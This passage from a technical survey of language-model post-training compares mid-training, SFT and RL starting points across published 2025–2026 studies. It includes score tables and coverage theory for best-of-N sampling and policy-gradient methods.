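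This table contains all four scores needed to calculate E, with the model mid-trained on mathematics and code in place of the original base model. For Llama with RL that used no science questions, the gap between the two rows grew from 1.5 points to 11.0, so E is 9.4 points after rounding. Granite's gap grew from 10.1 to 17.3 and Mistral's from 8.1 to 11.8. Science data in mid-training therefore raised both the score before RL and the gain from RL. For Llama, nearly all of the benefit appeared during RL.

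A likely reason is that the science data consisted of worked reasoning, which RL on mathematics and code then made more reliable. But five of the six scores before RL are below the 25% that guessing would give, which suggests the kind of answer-format problem that Lyu measured. Some of Llama's hidden benefit may therefore be knowledge that it couldn't yet express in a readable answer. Still, format alone is unlikely to explain why Granite reached 53% with science in mid-training and only 36% without it.

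### Mid-training for software agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. RL is harder on these tasks than in mathematics because one attempt can take dozens of steps and earns a reward only at the end. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang et al., 2025) prepared a model for this work by first teaching it the separate skills of finding a bug, fixing it and writing a test for it.

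One team mid-trained Qwen2.5-72B, a base model, on about 150 billion tokens. A third of these came from GitHub code changes rewritten as tasks in which the model finds the right file and edits it. Another 20 billion were records of human code changes, and the rest were 20 billion tokens of synthetic reasoning and agent data, repeated four times. The team then took versions mid-trained on 50, 100 and 150 billion tokens and fine-tuned each on the same 2,000 examples. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose with each increase in mid-training. This benchmark contains 500 real software issues, and the model's fix must pass the project's tests.

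After mid-training, the model went through SFT on long reasoning traces and then RL on single-turn editing tasks. To measure how much each stage helped, Yang and colleagues compared the model before mid-training and after each of the three stages. They fine-tuned all four versions on the same agent records, using from 100 to 5,016 of them. The final version needed only 100 records to match the base model's best result, which took all 5,016. The version with only mid-training did worse than the later versions when fine-tuned on almost no records, but it caught up with them by 200.

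Mid-training thus provided most of the improvement in how quickly the model learned to act as an agent. This result is about SFT, because the team ran no RL on the finished agents. They also didn't run their single-turn RL without mid-training, so E can't be computed for that stage either.

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) describes such a recipe more fully. The team tested it on Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, with 30 billion parameters, and Nemotron 3.5 Super, with 120 billion. The models trained on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, long enough for many whole repositories (all the files of a software project).

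| Data | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|
| Merged code changes with their issues and discussions | 40.8% |
| Whole repositories, with related files side by side | 20.0% |
| Text from the original pretraining data | 20.0% |
| Records of agents at work | 10.0% |
| Other long texts | 5.0% |
| Edits across files and histories of single files | 3.0% |
| Logs from building and testing software | 1.2% |

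The team kept the agent records to a small share of the mixture because they thought a mixture dominated by them would act like more SFT, and long SFT can reduce what a model later gains from RL. They also excluded the tools' outputs from the loss, so the model learned to predict only the agent's actions. In an earlier test, including those outputs lowered the SWE-bench Verified score after SFT by about 10 points.

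The next table compares each model with and without mid-training, after identical SFT on 100 billion tokens. Lightning had 500 billion tokens of mid-training and Super 280 billion.

| Model | Test | Without mid-training | With mid-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning | SWE-bench Verified | 60.7 | 64.5 | +3.8 |
| Lightning | SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.8 | 62.8 | +7.0 |
| Lightning | SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 | 35.5 | +3.5 |
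| Lightning | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 22.6 | 23.6 | +1.0 |
| Super | DeepSWE, long software tasks | 11.7 | 15.7 | +4.0 |
| Super | BrowseComp, web research | 61.8 | 64.8 | +3.0 |
| Super | SWE-bench Verified | 72.9 | 74.3 | +1.4 |
| Super | SWE-bench Multilingual | 69.0 | 67.9 | −1.1 |
| Super | SWE-bench Pro | 53.9 | 51.8 | −2.1 |

Each comparison is a single run, and the team warns that differences of one or two points may be noise. By that standard, Lightning shows no clear gain on Terminal-Bench, and Super shows none on three of its five tests. A shorter trial on Lightning used 100 billion tokens of the natural data without agent records. After full SFT, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose by less than 1 point, and the score on Terminal-Bench fell from 22.9 to 18.5.

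The gains from mid-training were larger when the models ran in unfamiliar harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Most of the tests above used a harness called OpenHands. In the shorter trial, mid-training added 3.8 points on SWE-bench Verified with OpenHands but an average of 11.6 points across six harnesses.

It is unclear how much of this depends on mid-training as a separate stage. In the 500-billion-token run, the model trained on 50 billion tokens of agent records, half as many tokens as the whole SFT stage. The team didn't compare mid-training with longer SFT or pretraining. The learning rate also involved a trade-off. In a test on Lightning, training on 100 billion tokens at the learning rate used for its main run lowered the MATH-500 score from 79.7% to 61.7%.

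In their one direct test of RL, Singhal and colleagues ran 20 GRPO steps on Lightning with and without mid-training, after full SFT. Unlike *PRISM*, they kept only questions that both models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which makes the comparison fairer to the weaker model.

| SWE-bench Verified | Before RL | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Without mid-training | 61.2 | 60.4 |
| With mid-training | 63.2 | 63.0 |

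E is 0.6 points, well within the noise, and neither model improved. The team likewise concludes that 20 steps with a single seed show only that the mid-trained model keeps its lead when RL begins, not that mid-training increases what RL can add.

### Using RL in the preparatory stage

On very hard problems, a model may produce no correct answers for RL to reward. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) first run a round of RL that rewards partial progress. They call this round mid-training, but they start from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has already been post-trained. Their results are therefore evidence about preparing a model for RL, and only indirectly about base models.

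They chose mathematics problems that this model failed in all of 64 attempts and for which a written solution existed. The model never sees the solution. A second copy of it acts as a judge, compares each attempt with the solution and gives a score from 1 to 5, which the team rescales to between 0 and 1. In one version, ExpRL-Outcome, the whole attempt earns this score. In the other, ExpRL-Process, the judge scores the attempt after each step, and a step earns the change in score:

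$$A_t=s_t-s_{t-1}\ \text{ for } t>1,\qquad A_1=s_1-s_T$$

Here s_t is the score after step t, T is the last step and A_t is the advantage of the tokens in step t. If the scores after three steps are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.5, the advantages are 0, +0.25 and −0.25. The model learns to repeat the useful second step even though the attempt failed.

The judge needs the right solution to do this well. In a check on mathematics, a 4B judge misjudged 17.8% of attempts with the correct solution, 39.2% without one and 50.4% with the solution to a different problem. (These rates average the errors on right and wrong attempts.)

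After 230 steps of this training, the team ran 500 steps of ordinary RL that rewarded only correct answers. They compared this preparation with three other ways to prepare the model on the same problems. The table shows average scores over four sets of competition problems. The unprepared model scored 42.5.

| Preparation | Before the later RL | After it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the written solutions | 4.8 | 24.7 | 19.9 |
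| Ordinary GRPO | 44.0 | 48.2 | 4.2 |
| Self-distillation | 41.8 | 48.8 | 7.0 |
| ExpRL-Outcome | 46.4 | 51.9 | 5.5 |
| ExpRL-Process | 46.6 | 51.3 | 4.7 |

In self-distillation, the model learns to match the predictions of a copy that can see the solution.

Both versions of ExpRL finished with the highest scores, mostly because they had the highest scores before the later RL began. ExpRL-Outcome finished 3.7 points ahead of ordinary GRPO, but it already led by 2.4 points before the later RL. Self-distillation gained more during the later RL than either version of ExpRL. The largest gain followed SFT on the written solutions, which had left the model almost unable to solve these problems, and RL restored only part of that ability. A large gain during RL therefore doesn't by itself show that a preparation method is good, and developers choosing a method should compare final scores first.

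The SFT result is also weak evidence about SFT in general, because the team trained a model that already reasoned well to imitate human solutions in a very different style. SFT on a better dataset would be a stronger competitor.

ExpRL is meant to widen the range of problems a model can solve. Xiang and colleagues measure this with pass@16, which rose from an average of 68.4% to between 70% and 71% before the later RL, a small increase given that the training problems were chosen because the model couldn't solve them. They also trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, science and code with the 4B judge. ExpRL-Outcome doubled the model's average on mathematics from 15.4% to 31.0%, ahead of ordinary GRPO at 24.9%. On code, ordinary GRPO did better, at 55.0% against 41.9%. A program can be tested directly by running it, and a correct one can look nothing like the reference solution. The team reports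 no later RL for this model, so these scores measure only its starting point for RL.

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, apply RL to ordinary text, so they don't need problems with solutions. A stronger model first inserts short thoughts into pretraining documents. For example, if a textbook factors 360 and states in the next sentence that it has 24 divisors, the inserted thought would supply the missing calculation. The model being trained learns from half of these documents by imitation. For the other half, it receives only the beginning of a passage, writes its own thoughts and then continues the text. A judge compares this continuation with the real one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

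Llama-3.1-8B averaged 38% on five mathematics and science tests after both steps and a final round of RL with verifiable rewards, compared with 12% after the final round alone. The full method also scored more than twice as high as mid-training on the same kind of text without thoughts, so training on more text can't account for the whole improvement.

The scores of 38% and 12% are M₁ and B₁, both measured after the final RL. They show that the preparation helped, but E also requires the two scores from before the final RL. Tan and colleagues do report that the imitation step alone brought significant gains and that the RL step helped most on competition problems. The stronger model wrote the thoughts used for imitation, so part of the improvement may come from Llama learning that model's reasoning.

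## Starting RL from a raw base model or from a fine-tuned checkpoint

Developers can start RL directly from a base model or run SFT first. DeepSeek tried both in January 2025. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it applied RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base to test whether a model could learn long reasoning from rewards alone. The model did, but its responses were hard to read and often mixed languages. For DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the same base model on examples of long, readable reasoning, so that RL would begin with a model that already wrote that way.

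Developers have disagreed about the SFT step ever since. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) point out that DeepSeek considered initial SFT necessary, while Meta warned in its Llama 4 report that too much SFT may constrain later RL. Zeng and colleagues found that SFT on short or general examples lowered Mistral-Small-24B's score after RL. These conclusions come from different base models and SFT data, so they may all be right.

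### RL at different points in pretraining

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) compared RL applied directly to a base model with RL applied after SFT, using the same pretraining checkpoints for both. They pretrained a 1B model with the OLMo-2 design on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints throughout. They trained each checkpoint in three ways: RL alone (zero RL), SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL. The questions came from OpenMathInstruct and resembled those in GSM8K or MATH. SFT used one worked solution per question, while RL used only the final answer. They ran every method until its scores leveled off, so short training runs can't explain the differences in results.

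On GSM8K, zero RL raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18% after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, although the most efficient amount for a 1B model is usually estimated at about 20 billion. From 10 billion tokens onward, zero RL did about as well as SFT followed by RL and better than SFT alone, even though the model saw no worked solutions during post-training.

The earliest successes depended on the random seed. From checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL failed with some seeds, and the scores above come from the seeds that worked. A developer who ran RL only once from such a checkpoint could easily end up with a failed run. In one failed run, the reward on held-out questions never got past 10%, which is the partial credit the team gave for a correctly formatted answer. The training reward looked almost the same as in a successful run, so the failure couldn't be detected from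 it.

Zero RL did less well on MATH. It improved the checkpoints but stayed behind SFT followed by RL throughout pretraining. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **A larger model.** A 4B model pretrained on the same text scored higher before and after RL, but it gained no more from RL than the 1B model.
- **More mathematics in pretraining.** Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the 1B model's pretraining made the gain from RL much larger. Zero RL then matched SFT alone and came closer to SFT followed by RL.

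The added text included more than a billion tokens of worked solutions to MATH-style problems. The model therefore learned some of what SFT would otherwise have taught during pretraining, and the result doesn't show that zero RL can work without such examples.

### Whether SFT narrows what a model can solve

Bansal and colleagues also claim that zero RL widens the range of problems a model can solve, while RL after SFT narrows it. They base this on changes in pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K:

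| Training step | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the base model | Up | Up a lot |
| RL after SFT | Up | Down slightly |
| Zero RL on the same base model | Up | Up |

SFT had already raised pass@32 considerably before RL began, which left RL less room to raise it further. With 10 billion or more tokens of pretraining, RL from the base model and RL from the fine-tuned checkpoint ended with about the same pass@32. The narrowing is therefore a small loss during RL, and the fine-tuned model can still solve about as many problems as the zero RL model.

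Training on varied solutions widened the range of problems the model could solve more than RL did. OpenMathInstruct contains about 23 solutions per question, and SFT on all of them produced a model that beat every RL version on pass@8 and pass@32. Adding RL after this SFT gave the best pass@1. But few developers have that many good solutions to each problem.

The team suspects that RL after SFT mostly refines known solutions because the model has already studied the answers to the same questions. This would fit the results of *DeepSeekMath* and of Zhao and colleagues, in which RL left pass@k flat or slightly lower in models already trained on questions with worked solutions. Researchers could test this explanation by using separate questions for SFT and RL.

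SFT also lowered the average score on six general benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while zero RL left the scores almost unchanged. Part of this difference may come from the SFT learning rate, which was 40 times the RL learning rate. Springer and colleagues found that lower learning rates reduce this kind of forgetting. The SFT data was also entirely mathematical, whereas developers of general-purpose models usually mix in other material.

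Bansal and colleagues then combined the two methods by averaging an SFT update and an RL update at each step. Among the methods that used one solution per question, the combination gave the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint and preserved the general scores. Its pass@1 was lower than with zero RL or SFT alone, so it is better for developers who plan to sample many answers than for those who need one reliable answer.

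### When more SFT stops helping

Companies often assign SFT and RL to separate teams, and the SFT team hands over the checkpoint with the highest score. Kang and colleagues tested whether this checkpoint also gives the best model after RL. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base on different selections of reasoning examples, ran GRPO on each version, and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics tests. Only the Qwen model was a raw base model, since the developers of the other two had already post-trained them.

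| Change in SFT | Model | Score after SFT | Score after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| More examples | Mistral | Rises | Rises |
| More examples | Qwen3 | Rises a lot | Stays about the same |
| More passes over the same examples | Mistral | Rises for up to four passes | Levels off after two |
| More passes over the same examples | Qwen3 | Well above the base model | Falls |
| Only the shortest examples | Mistral and Llama | Rises faster than with random examples | Lower than with random examples |

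Short examples resemble what the model already writes, so it learns to imitate them quickly, but the team argues that they teach less of the long reasoning that RL can build on. Repeating examples can also raise the SFT score without preparing the model for RL. In one trial on Llama, SFT on varied examples without repetition gave a MATH-500 score about 5% lower than SFT on repeated examples, but about 6% higher after RL.

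With the same SFT budget, two passes over half the examples usually gave better results than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. The harm came from repeating examples many more times than that.

Whether SFT helped Qwen3 depended on the examples. Fine-tuning on the longest examples improved its final score, and a mixture of the 10,000 longest and 10,000 shortest gave the best result. Other selections led to a clearly worse final score than RL without SFT. A strong base model may still benefit from SFT if the examples demonstrate something it doesn't already do well.

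### Judging a checkpoint before RL

Since the SFT score can mislead, Kang and colleagues propose two other indicators. One is generalization loss, the average prediction loss on reasoning examples held out of SFT. When a model trains on the same examples many times, its accuracy may keep rising while this loss also rises sharply, a sign that the model is memorizing them. Models with a higher loss gained less from RL. The other is pass@64, measured after SFT.

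The table gives the rank correlation between each indicator's prediction and the score after RL. A value of 1 means the indicator ranks the checkpoints in the same order as their scores after RL.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Generalization loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
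| Which examples | Llama | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Which examples | Mistral | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Generalization loss has no values in the last two rows because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different kinds of examples.

The indicators predict exact scores less reliably. The team fitted a line to half of the checkpoints and used it to predict the other half. Across ten Mistral checkpoints that differed in the number of training examples and passes, pass@1 explained 29% of the variation in final scores, pass@64 57% and generalization loss 79%. With so few checkpoints, the results changed a lot depending on which half the team used for the fit. Predicting a score this way also requires some completed RL runs, but ranking checkpoints requires none. The team did not test the indicators statistically on Qwen3 because its final scores were too close together.

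In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared SFT loss functions on logic puzzles. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the loss function with the best score after SFT had the worst score after RL, and pass@k at large k didn't always predict the final ranking either.

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, found a more extreme case in programming. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for between 1 and 5.8 passes over 5,000 problems and then ran 400 steps of GRPO. Before RL, every checkpoint had a pass@64 between 89.7% and 93.2%, and the checkpoint with the most SFT had a higher pass@1 than the one with the least. During RL, however, pass@10 peaked at 48.1% for the checkpoint with the most SFT and 80.6% for the one with the least.

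They propose measuring entropy before RL instead. It was 0.227 for the checkpoint trained for one pass and 0.120 for the one trained for 5.8, and checkpoints with higher entropy tended to do better in RL. A model with low entropy writes similar answers each time, so more groups of rollouts receive identical rewards, which give GRPO no signal. At a success rate of 8.3%, half of all groups of eight rollouts have identical rewards.

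This explains why the most fine-tuned checkpoint couldn't recover, but not why it declined. Before RL, it solved 18.7% of problems per attempt, well above 8.3%, but in one run the rate fell to 2% by step 200. So RL itself pushed the model into the range where it stopped learning, and low entropy may have made that more likely.

The size of the effect also depends on how it is measured. When Aphale and Liu tested the models after RL with 128 samples per problem, pass@10 was 59.7% for the checkpoint with the least SFT and 55.3% for the one with the most. By this measure, RL lowered pass@10 for all five checkpoints. The test contained only 40 problems, so the 32-point gap between the best scores during training probably overstates the harm from extra SFT.

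A stronger base model was less sensitive to the amount of SFT. The team ran the same procedure on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which solved 35% to 41% of problems per attempt after SFT. All four versions ended with a pass@10 between 84% and 88%, and more SFT did no visible harm.

### Restoring the ability to learn after too much SFT

A network's plasticity is its ability to keep learning from new training. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to restore plasticity in models that had lost it. They fine-tuned EvoLM-4B on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes, then applied the same RL to both versions. The 32-pass version scored slightly higher before RL, but its entropy was much lower (0.024 compared with 0.184). During RL it had larger gradients, yet its parameters changed less and its scores improved less.

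The team's repair method, called Rejuvenation, has two steps. It first averages the overtrained model with the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{fused}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{SFT}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

Here θ is a model's parameters, and α is the share kept from the overtrained model, usually 0.5, which halves every change SFT made. The method then finds the tokens where SFT changed the model's entropy most, identifies the neurons that contribute most to the model's predictions there, and resets those neurons to their base-model values.

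| Starting point for RL | Average before RL | Average after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes of SFT | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, then Rejuvenation | 5.4 | 17.5 |

Rejuvenation led to the largest gain during RL, but partly because it had lowered the starting score. The final scores are a fairer comparison. The repaired model finished 0.5 points ahead of the model with only 2 passes, so the repair did about as well as stopping SFT earlier would have. Averaging the parameters without resetting any neurons was enough to bring the score to 17.0.

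The 0.5-point lead is also doubtful. The repaired model scored slightly lower on the five mathematics tests, 19.7 compared with 20.0. Its lead came from three multiple-choice tests, on which both models scored near or below chance. The difference there may reflect how often each model gave a readable answer.

In a second experiment, the team trained Qwen3-8B on τ-bench, where a model acts as a customer service agent. On the retail tasks, the overtrained model reached 70.3% after RL, the moderately trained one 78.3% and the repaired one 77.0%. On the airline tasks, the overtrained model scored highest at 19.9%, compared with 16.1% for the moderately trained one and 17.5% for the repaired one. The paper claims that Rejuvenation fully restored performance on both sets, but these scores support a clear recovery only in retail.

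Rejuvenation is most useful to someone who has the overtrained model and its base model but can't repeat SFT. Developers who control the SFT stage can try to prevent the problem. Zhang and colleagues do this with PEAR, which gives less weight to parts of an example that the model would be unlikely to continue in the same way. In one version, the loss on token t has the weight

$$w_t=\gamma^{T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}$$

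The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the question, y_j the j-th token of the example solution, y_{<j} everything before that token, and T the solution's length.
- π_θ is the probability under the model in training, and π_data the probability under the model that wrote the solution.
- γ is a number up to 1 that keeps the weights stable over long solutions.

Suppose two tokens remain. The model that wrote the solution gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.72. If the model in training gives each a probability of 0.3, the product is 0.09. With γ at 1, the current token gets a weight of 0.09/0.72, or 0.125. The idea is that the model will rarely follow this path during RL, so there is little point in teaching it the first step.

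The largest reported gain in pass@1 was on logic puzzles with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. After the same RL, the model reached a pass@1 of 38.3% if SFT had used PEAR and 13.1% if it had been ordinary SFT. On the 2025 AIME, another small model's pass@8 after RL rose from 5% to 35%, but that test has only 30 questions.

### Base and instruction-tuned models as search agents

A developer can also start from an instruction-tuned model that someone else has released. In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared such models with their base versions on answering questions with a search engine. To avoid paying for searches during training, they had a second language model write the search results. That model wrote unhelpful results more often as training went on, which made the task harder. The reward depended on how many words the answer shared with the correct one.

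In the Qwen2.5 runs, the instruction-tuned models earned higher rewards at first because they were better at following the instructions for calling the search engine. The base models improved more and caught up. The table gives the final accuracy for three ways of training, averaged over seven question sets.

| Model | Version | Simulated search | Real search | No search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 40.9 | 39.5 | 27.2 |
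| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruction-tuned | 39.1 | 38.2 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Base | 34.5 | 32.8 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Instruction-tuned | 31.7 | 28.1 | 19.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Base | 36.1 | 34.2 | 24.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Instruction-tuned | 31.0 | 30.5 | 26.6 |

The base version finished ahead in all six comparisons with search, but the two 3B base models finished behind when answering from memory. An early lead in following instructions therefore didn't last, though base models weren't better starting points for every task. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of SFT, because Alibaba and Meta had used several kinds of post-training on the instruction-tuned versions.

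### Choosing a start

The choice of starting point depends most on how often the base model already solves the RL questions. If it solves a fair share of them, as Qwen3-4B does in mathematics, zero RL is a sensible default, and a developer should add SFT only after checking that it improves the score after RL. If the model almost never succeeds, SFT or mid-training has to come first. In *PRISM*, for example, RL on the original Granite, Llama and Mistral models left their AIME scores near zero.

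Sampling more answers per question does little to make up for a weak starting checkpoint. Bansal and colleagues trained OLMo-2 1B with 5 and with 64 rollouts per question. Final accuracy was similar, and training with 5 rollouts generally took less compute, even on questions the model had solved in at most 8 of 64 attempts.

The task can favor SFT even when the base model is strong. Training on examples of the desired behavior helps when a product needs readable responses in one language or must follow a strict procedure for using tools. One or two passes over varied examples, some long, are safer here than many passes over a small set. Developers can save several checkpoints during SFT and compare their held-out loss, pass@64 and entropy before choosing one. If keeping the model's other abilities matters more, zero RL has an advantage, at least in the small models tested so far.

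With a small RL budget, starting from a fine-tuned or instruction-tuned checkpoint is usually better because the model doesn't use its first steps learning the format. With a larger budget, a capable base model has time to catch up. A short trial of both can therefore favor the wrong one, and Kang and colleagues likewise warn that the model that improves fastest at first may not finish best.

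## What theory says about the limits a base model sets

Theorists have studied how much probability a base model must assign to good answers before sampling or RL can use them. Their results are exact but hold for models and problems much simpler than real ones.

### Coverage and best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and a reward function picks the best. With a reward of 1 or 0, its success rate is pass@N. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, prove that its success depends on the model's coverage. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied clipping.) They measure coverage with

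$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x\sim\mu,\ y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is a prompt drawn from the distribution μ, and y is a complete response.
- π is the distribution the model should cover, such as the pretraining data or a policy that solves the task.
- π̂ is the trained model.

The formula gives the share of π's responses that the model produces at most 1/N times as often as π does, so a lower value means better coverage. If π always gives one particular solution and the model gives it with probability 0.02, the ratio of π's probability to the model's is 50, so the solution is uncovered at N = 32 and covered at N = 64.

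Good coverage is enough for best-of-N to work well. If Cov_M is at most one half, 2M ln(1/ε) samples bring the success rate to within Cov_M + ε of π's. The model almost certainly produces the covered responses within that many samples, so the uncovered responses account for all but ε of this bound.

Good coverage is also necessary in a weaker sense, because a model with poor coverage is guaranteed to fail on some task, though not on every task. For any model, Chen and colleagues construct a reward function that gives credit only for responses the model produces at most 1/(2N) times as often as π does. The model's chance of producing a rewarded response in N samples is then at most half of π's chance in a single sample.

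### Two models with the same loss

Suppose we test two models on 100 problems, each with one correct response. Model A gives the correct response a probability of 0.10 on every problem. Model B gives it a probability of 0.40 on 90 problems and about 0.0000004 on the other ten. Log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct response. It is about 2.30 for both models, since B's average is 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 14.7.

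| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Solved with 1 sample | 10% | 36% |
| Solved within 8 samples | 57% | 88% |
| Solved within 32 samples | 97% | 90% |
| Uncovered at N = 32 | 0% | 10% |

A overtakes B at 22 samples. The loss can't predict this because it averages B's enormous penalties on ten problems with its small penalties on the other problems.

B would give GRPO more to learn from at first, because more of its groups of eight would contain a right answer, and RL could quickly bring it close to 90%. But on the other ten problems, it would produce only one correct response in about 31,000 passes with eight rollouts each. A would learn more slowly but could improve on every problem. So B is the better start for a short RL run, and A is better for a long one unless what B learns on the 90 problems helps it with the other ten.

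### Why next-token training improves coverage

Cross-entropy, the loss in next-token training, is a poor predictor of coverage. Chen and colleagues prove a bound that connects the two, but it can be extremely loose. Calculated from a loss of 2.30 alone, the bound is about ten billion samples to reduce the failure rate to 10%, while model A needs only 22.

The loss for a whole response adds up the penalties of all its tokens, so it tends to grow with length. A few nearly impossible responses can also dominate it. Coverage counts each of these as a single miss, however large the penalty. Chen and colleagues use this difference to prove that coverage can improve with less data than cross-entropy needs:

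1. Training looks for the model that gives the examples the highest total log probability.
2. Each example that a model gives at most 1/N of its true probability costs that model at least ln N, compared with the true distribution.
3. The model can make up for this by fitting accidents in the other examples, but the flexibility of the model class limits how much it can gain.
4. A model with too many misses therefore can't have the highest total, so training won't select it.

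Suppose fitting accidents in 1,000 examples can gain at most 70 units of log probability. Missing an example by a factor of 1,000 costs at least 6.9, so the selected model can miss only about ten examples that badly. A miss by a factor of a million costs 13.8, so it can make only about five of those. The theorem has the form

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\ \lesssim\ \frac{C_{\mathrm{fine}}}{\ln N}+C_{\mathrm{coarse}}$$

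where ≲ leaves out constant factors. C_fine limits the gain per example from fitting accidents, and C_coarse accounts for responses too rare to appear in the data. Neither depends explicitly on response length, whereas the excess cross-entropy can grow in proportion to it.

Expected loss and coverage can differ greatly when some responses are rare. If one response in 1,000 is of a rare type, a training set of 500 examples has a 61% chance of containing none of that type. The best-fitting model then gives the type zero probability, so its expected loss is infinite even though it fails to cover only 0.1% of responses. RL with 0/1 rewards could never find those responses.

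The theorem applies to the model that fits the data best, so coverage can still get worse during training. Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. In one experiment, 90% of the graphs required one rule for choosing a path and 10% required the opposite rule, and the model couldn't learn to tell the two kinds apart. Its loss fell throughout fine-tuning, but its coverage peaked midway. After that, the model increasingly favored the common rule, becoming less like model A and more like model B.

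The team therefore proposes choosing checkpoints by a tournament instead of by loss. They compare each checkpoint with every other and measure the share of held-out examples to which the other gives at least N times as much probability. They then select the checkpoint whose highest share across these comparisons is smallest. In the graph experiment, this method selected better checkpoints for pass@N than choosing by lowest loss did.

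### When good coverage isn't enough for RL

Best-of-N always samples from the base model, but RL samples from a model that keeps changing. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that a model can start with good coverage and lose it during RL. They measure coverage by the average number of samples needed to get a best response, which would be 10 for model A and about 250,000 for model B.

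One theorem concerns REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method behind PPO and GRPO. In a constructed case with one prompt, the base model needs at most six samples on average, but REINFORCE needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/√ε to come within ε of the maximum reward. The probability of the best response first collapses while the average reward rises, and training then stalls. This happens even with exact gradients and a penalty for drifting from the base model.

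A small example shows how such a decline can begin. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.2, and a nearly as good answer has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.6. The remaining probability is spread over thousands of worthless answers. If the model has a separate score for each answer, REINFORCE changes that score in proportion to

$$\pi_y\,(r_y-J)$$

where π_y is the answer's probability, r_y its reward and J the average reward, here 0.74. The best answer's score rises by 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 units, and the second answer's by 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer becomes slightly less likely even though the average reward increases.

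This can't happen with 0/1 rewards on a single prompt, because the average reward is then the probability of a right answer. The theorem is therefore more relevant to rewards with partial credit. In ordinary RLVR, a similar loss would have to come from sampling noise or updates on other problems.

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues periodically reset the reference model to the latest version of the trained model. A strong penalty then keeps the model close to where each round of training started, but it can still move far from the base model over many rounds. They prove that versions of PPO and GRPO with these resets can use a base model's coverage efficiently if only a final linear layer is trained.

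### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, ask how many reward checks RL needs for problems on which the base model does well or badly. They also study a model in which only the final layer learns:

$$p_w(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\ \propto\ \exp\big(\langle w,\phi(x,y_{\le i})\rangle\big)$$

Here φ is a fixed set of features computed from the prompt and the tokens so far, and w is the vector of weights that training changes. Each problem has exactly one correct response of H tokens, with k options for each token. The main assumption is that some weight vector of length 1 scores the correct next token higher than every alternative by at least a margin γ, whenever the earlier tokens are correct.

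Their positive result applies to problems on which the model that writes the training responses gives the correct one with a probability of at least α throughout. After T updates, the average error on these problems is, up to constant and logarithmic factors, at most

$$\frac{1}{s_\alpha\,\alpha\,\gamma^2\,T}$$

where s_α is the share of problems that meet the condition. For model A, α is 0.10 and s_α is 1, so the bound is 10/(γ²T). For B's 90 easier problems, it is about 2.8/(γ²T), so B needs fewer than a third as many updates to reach the same guarantee. For all 100 problems, B's bound is 250,000 times as large as A's.

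The negative result uses the likelihood quantile, Q(ε), which is roughly the base model's highest probability of a correct response among the worst ε of problems. To bring the error below ε, any learner may need at least about

$$\frac{1}{Q(\varepsilon)\,\gamma^2}$$

reward checks, up to logarithmic factors. For model B, Q(0.2) is 0.4, but Q(0.05) is 0.0000004. If the base model does no better than random guessing on its worst problems, Q(ε) is 1/k^H, and the number of checks grows exponentially with response length.

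Guessing a 20-digit code is a problem of this kind. There are 10²⁰ possible codes, and if the only feedback is whether the lock opens, a failed guess rules out just one of them.

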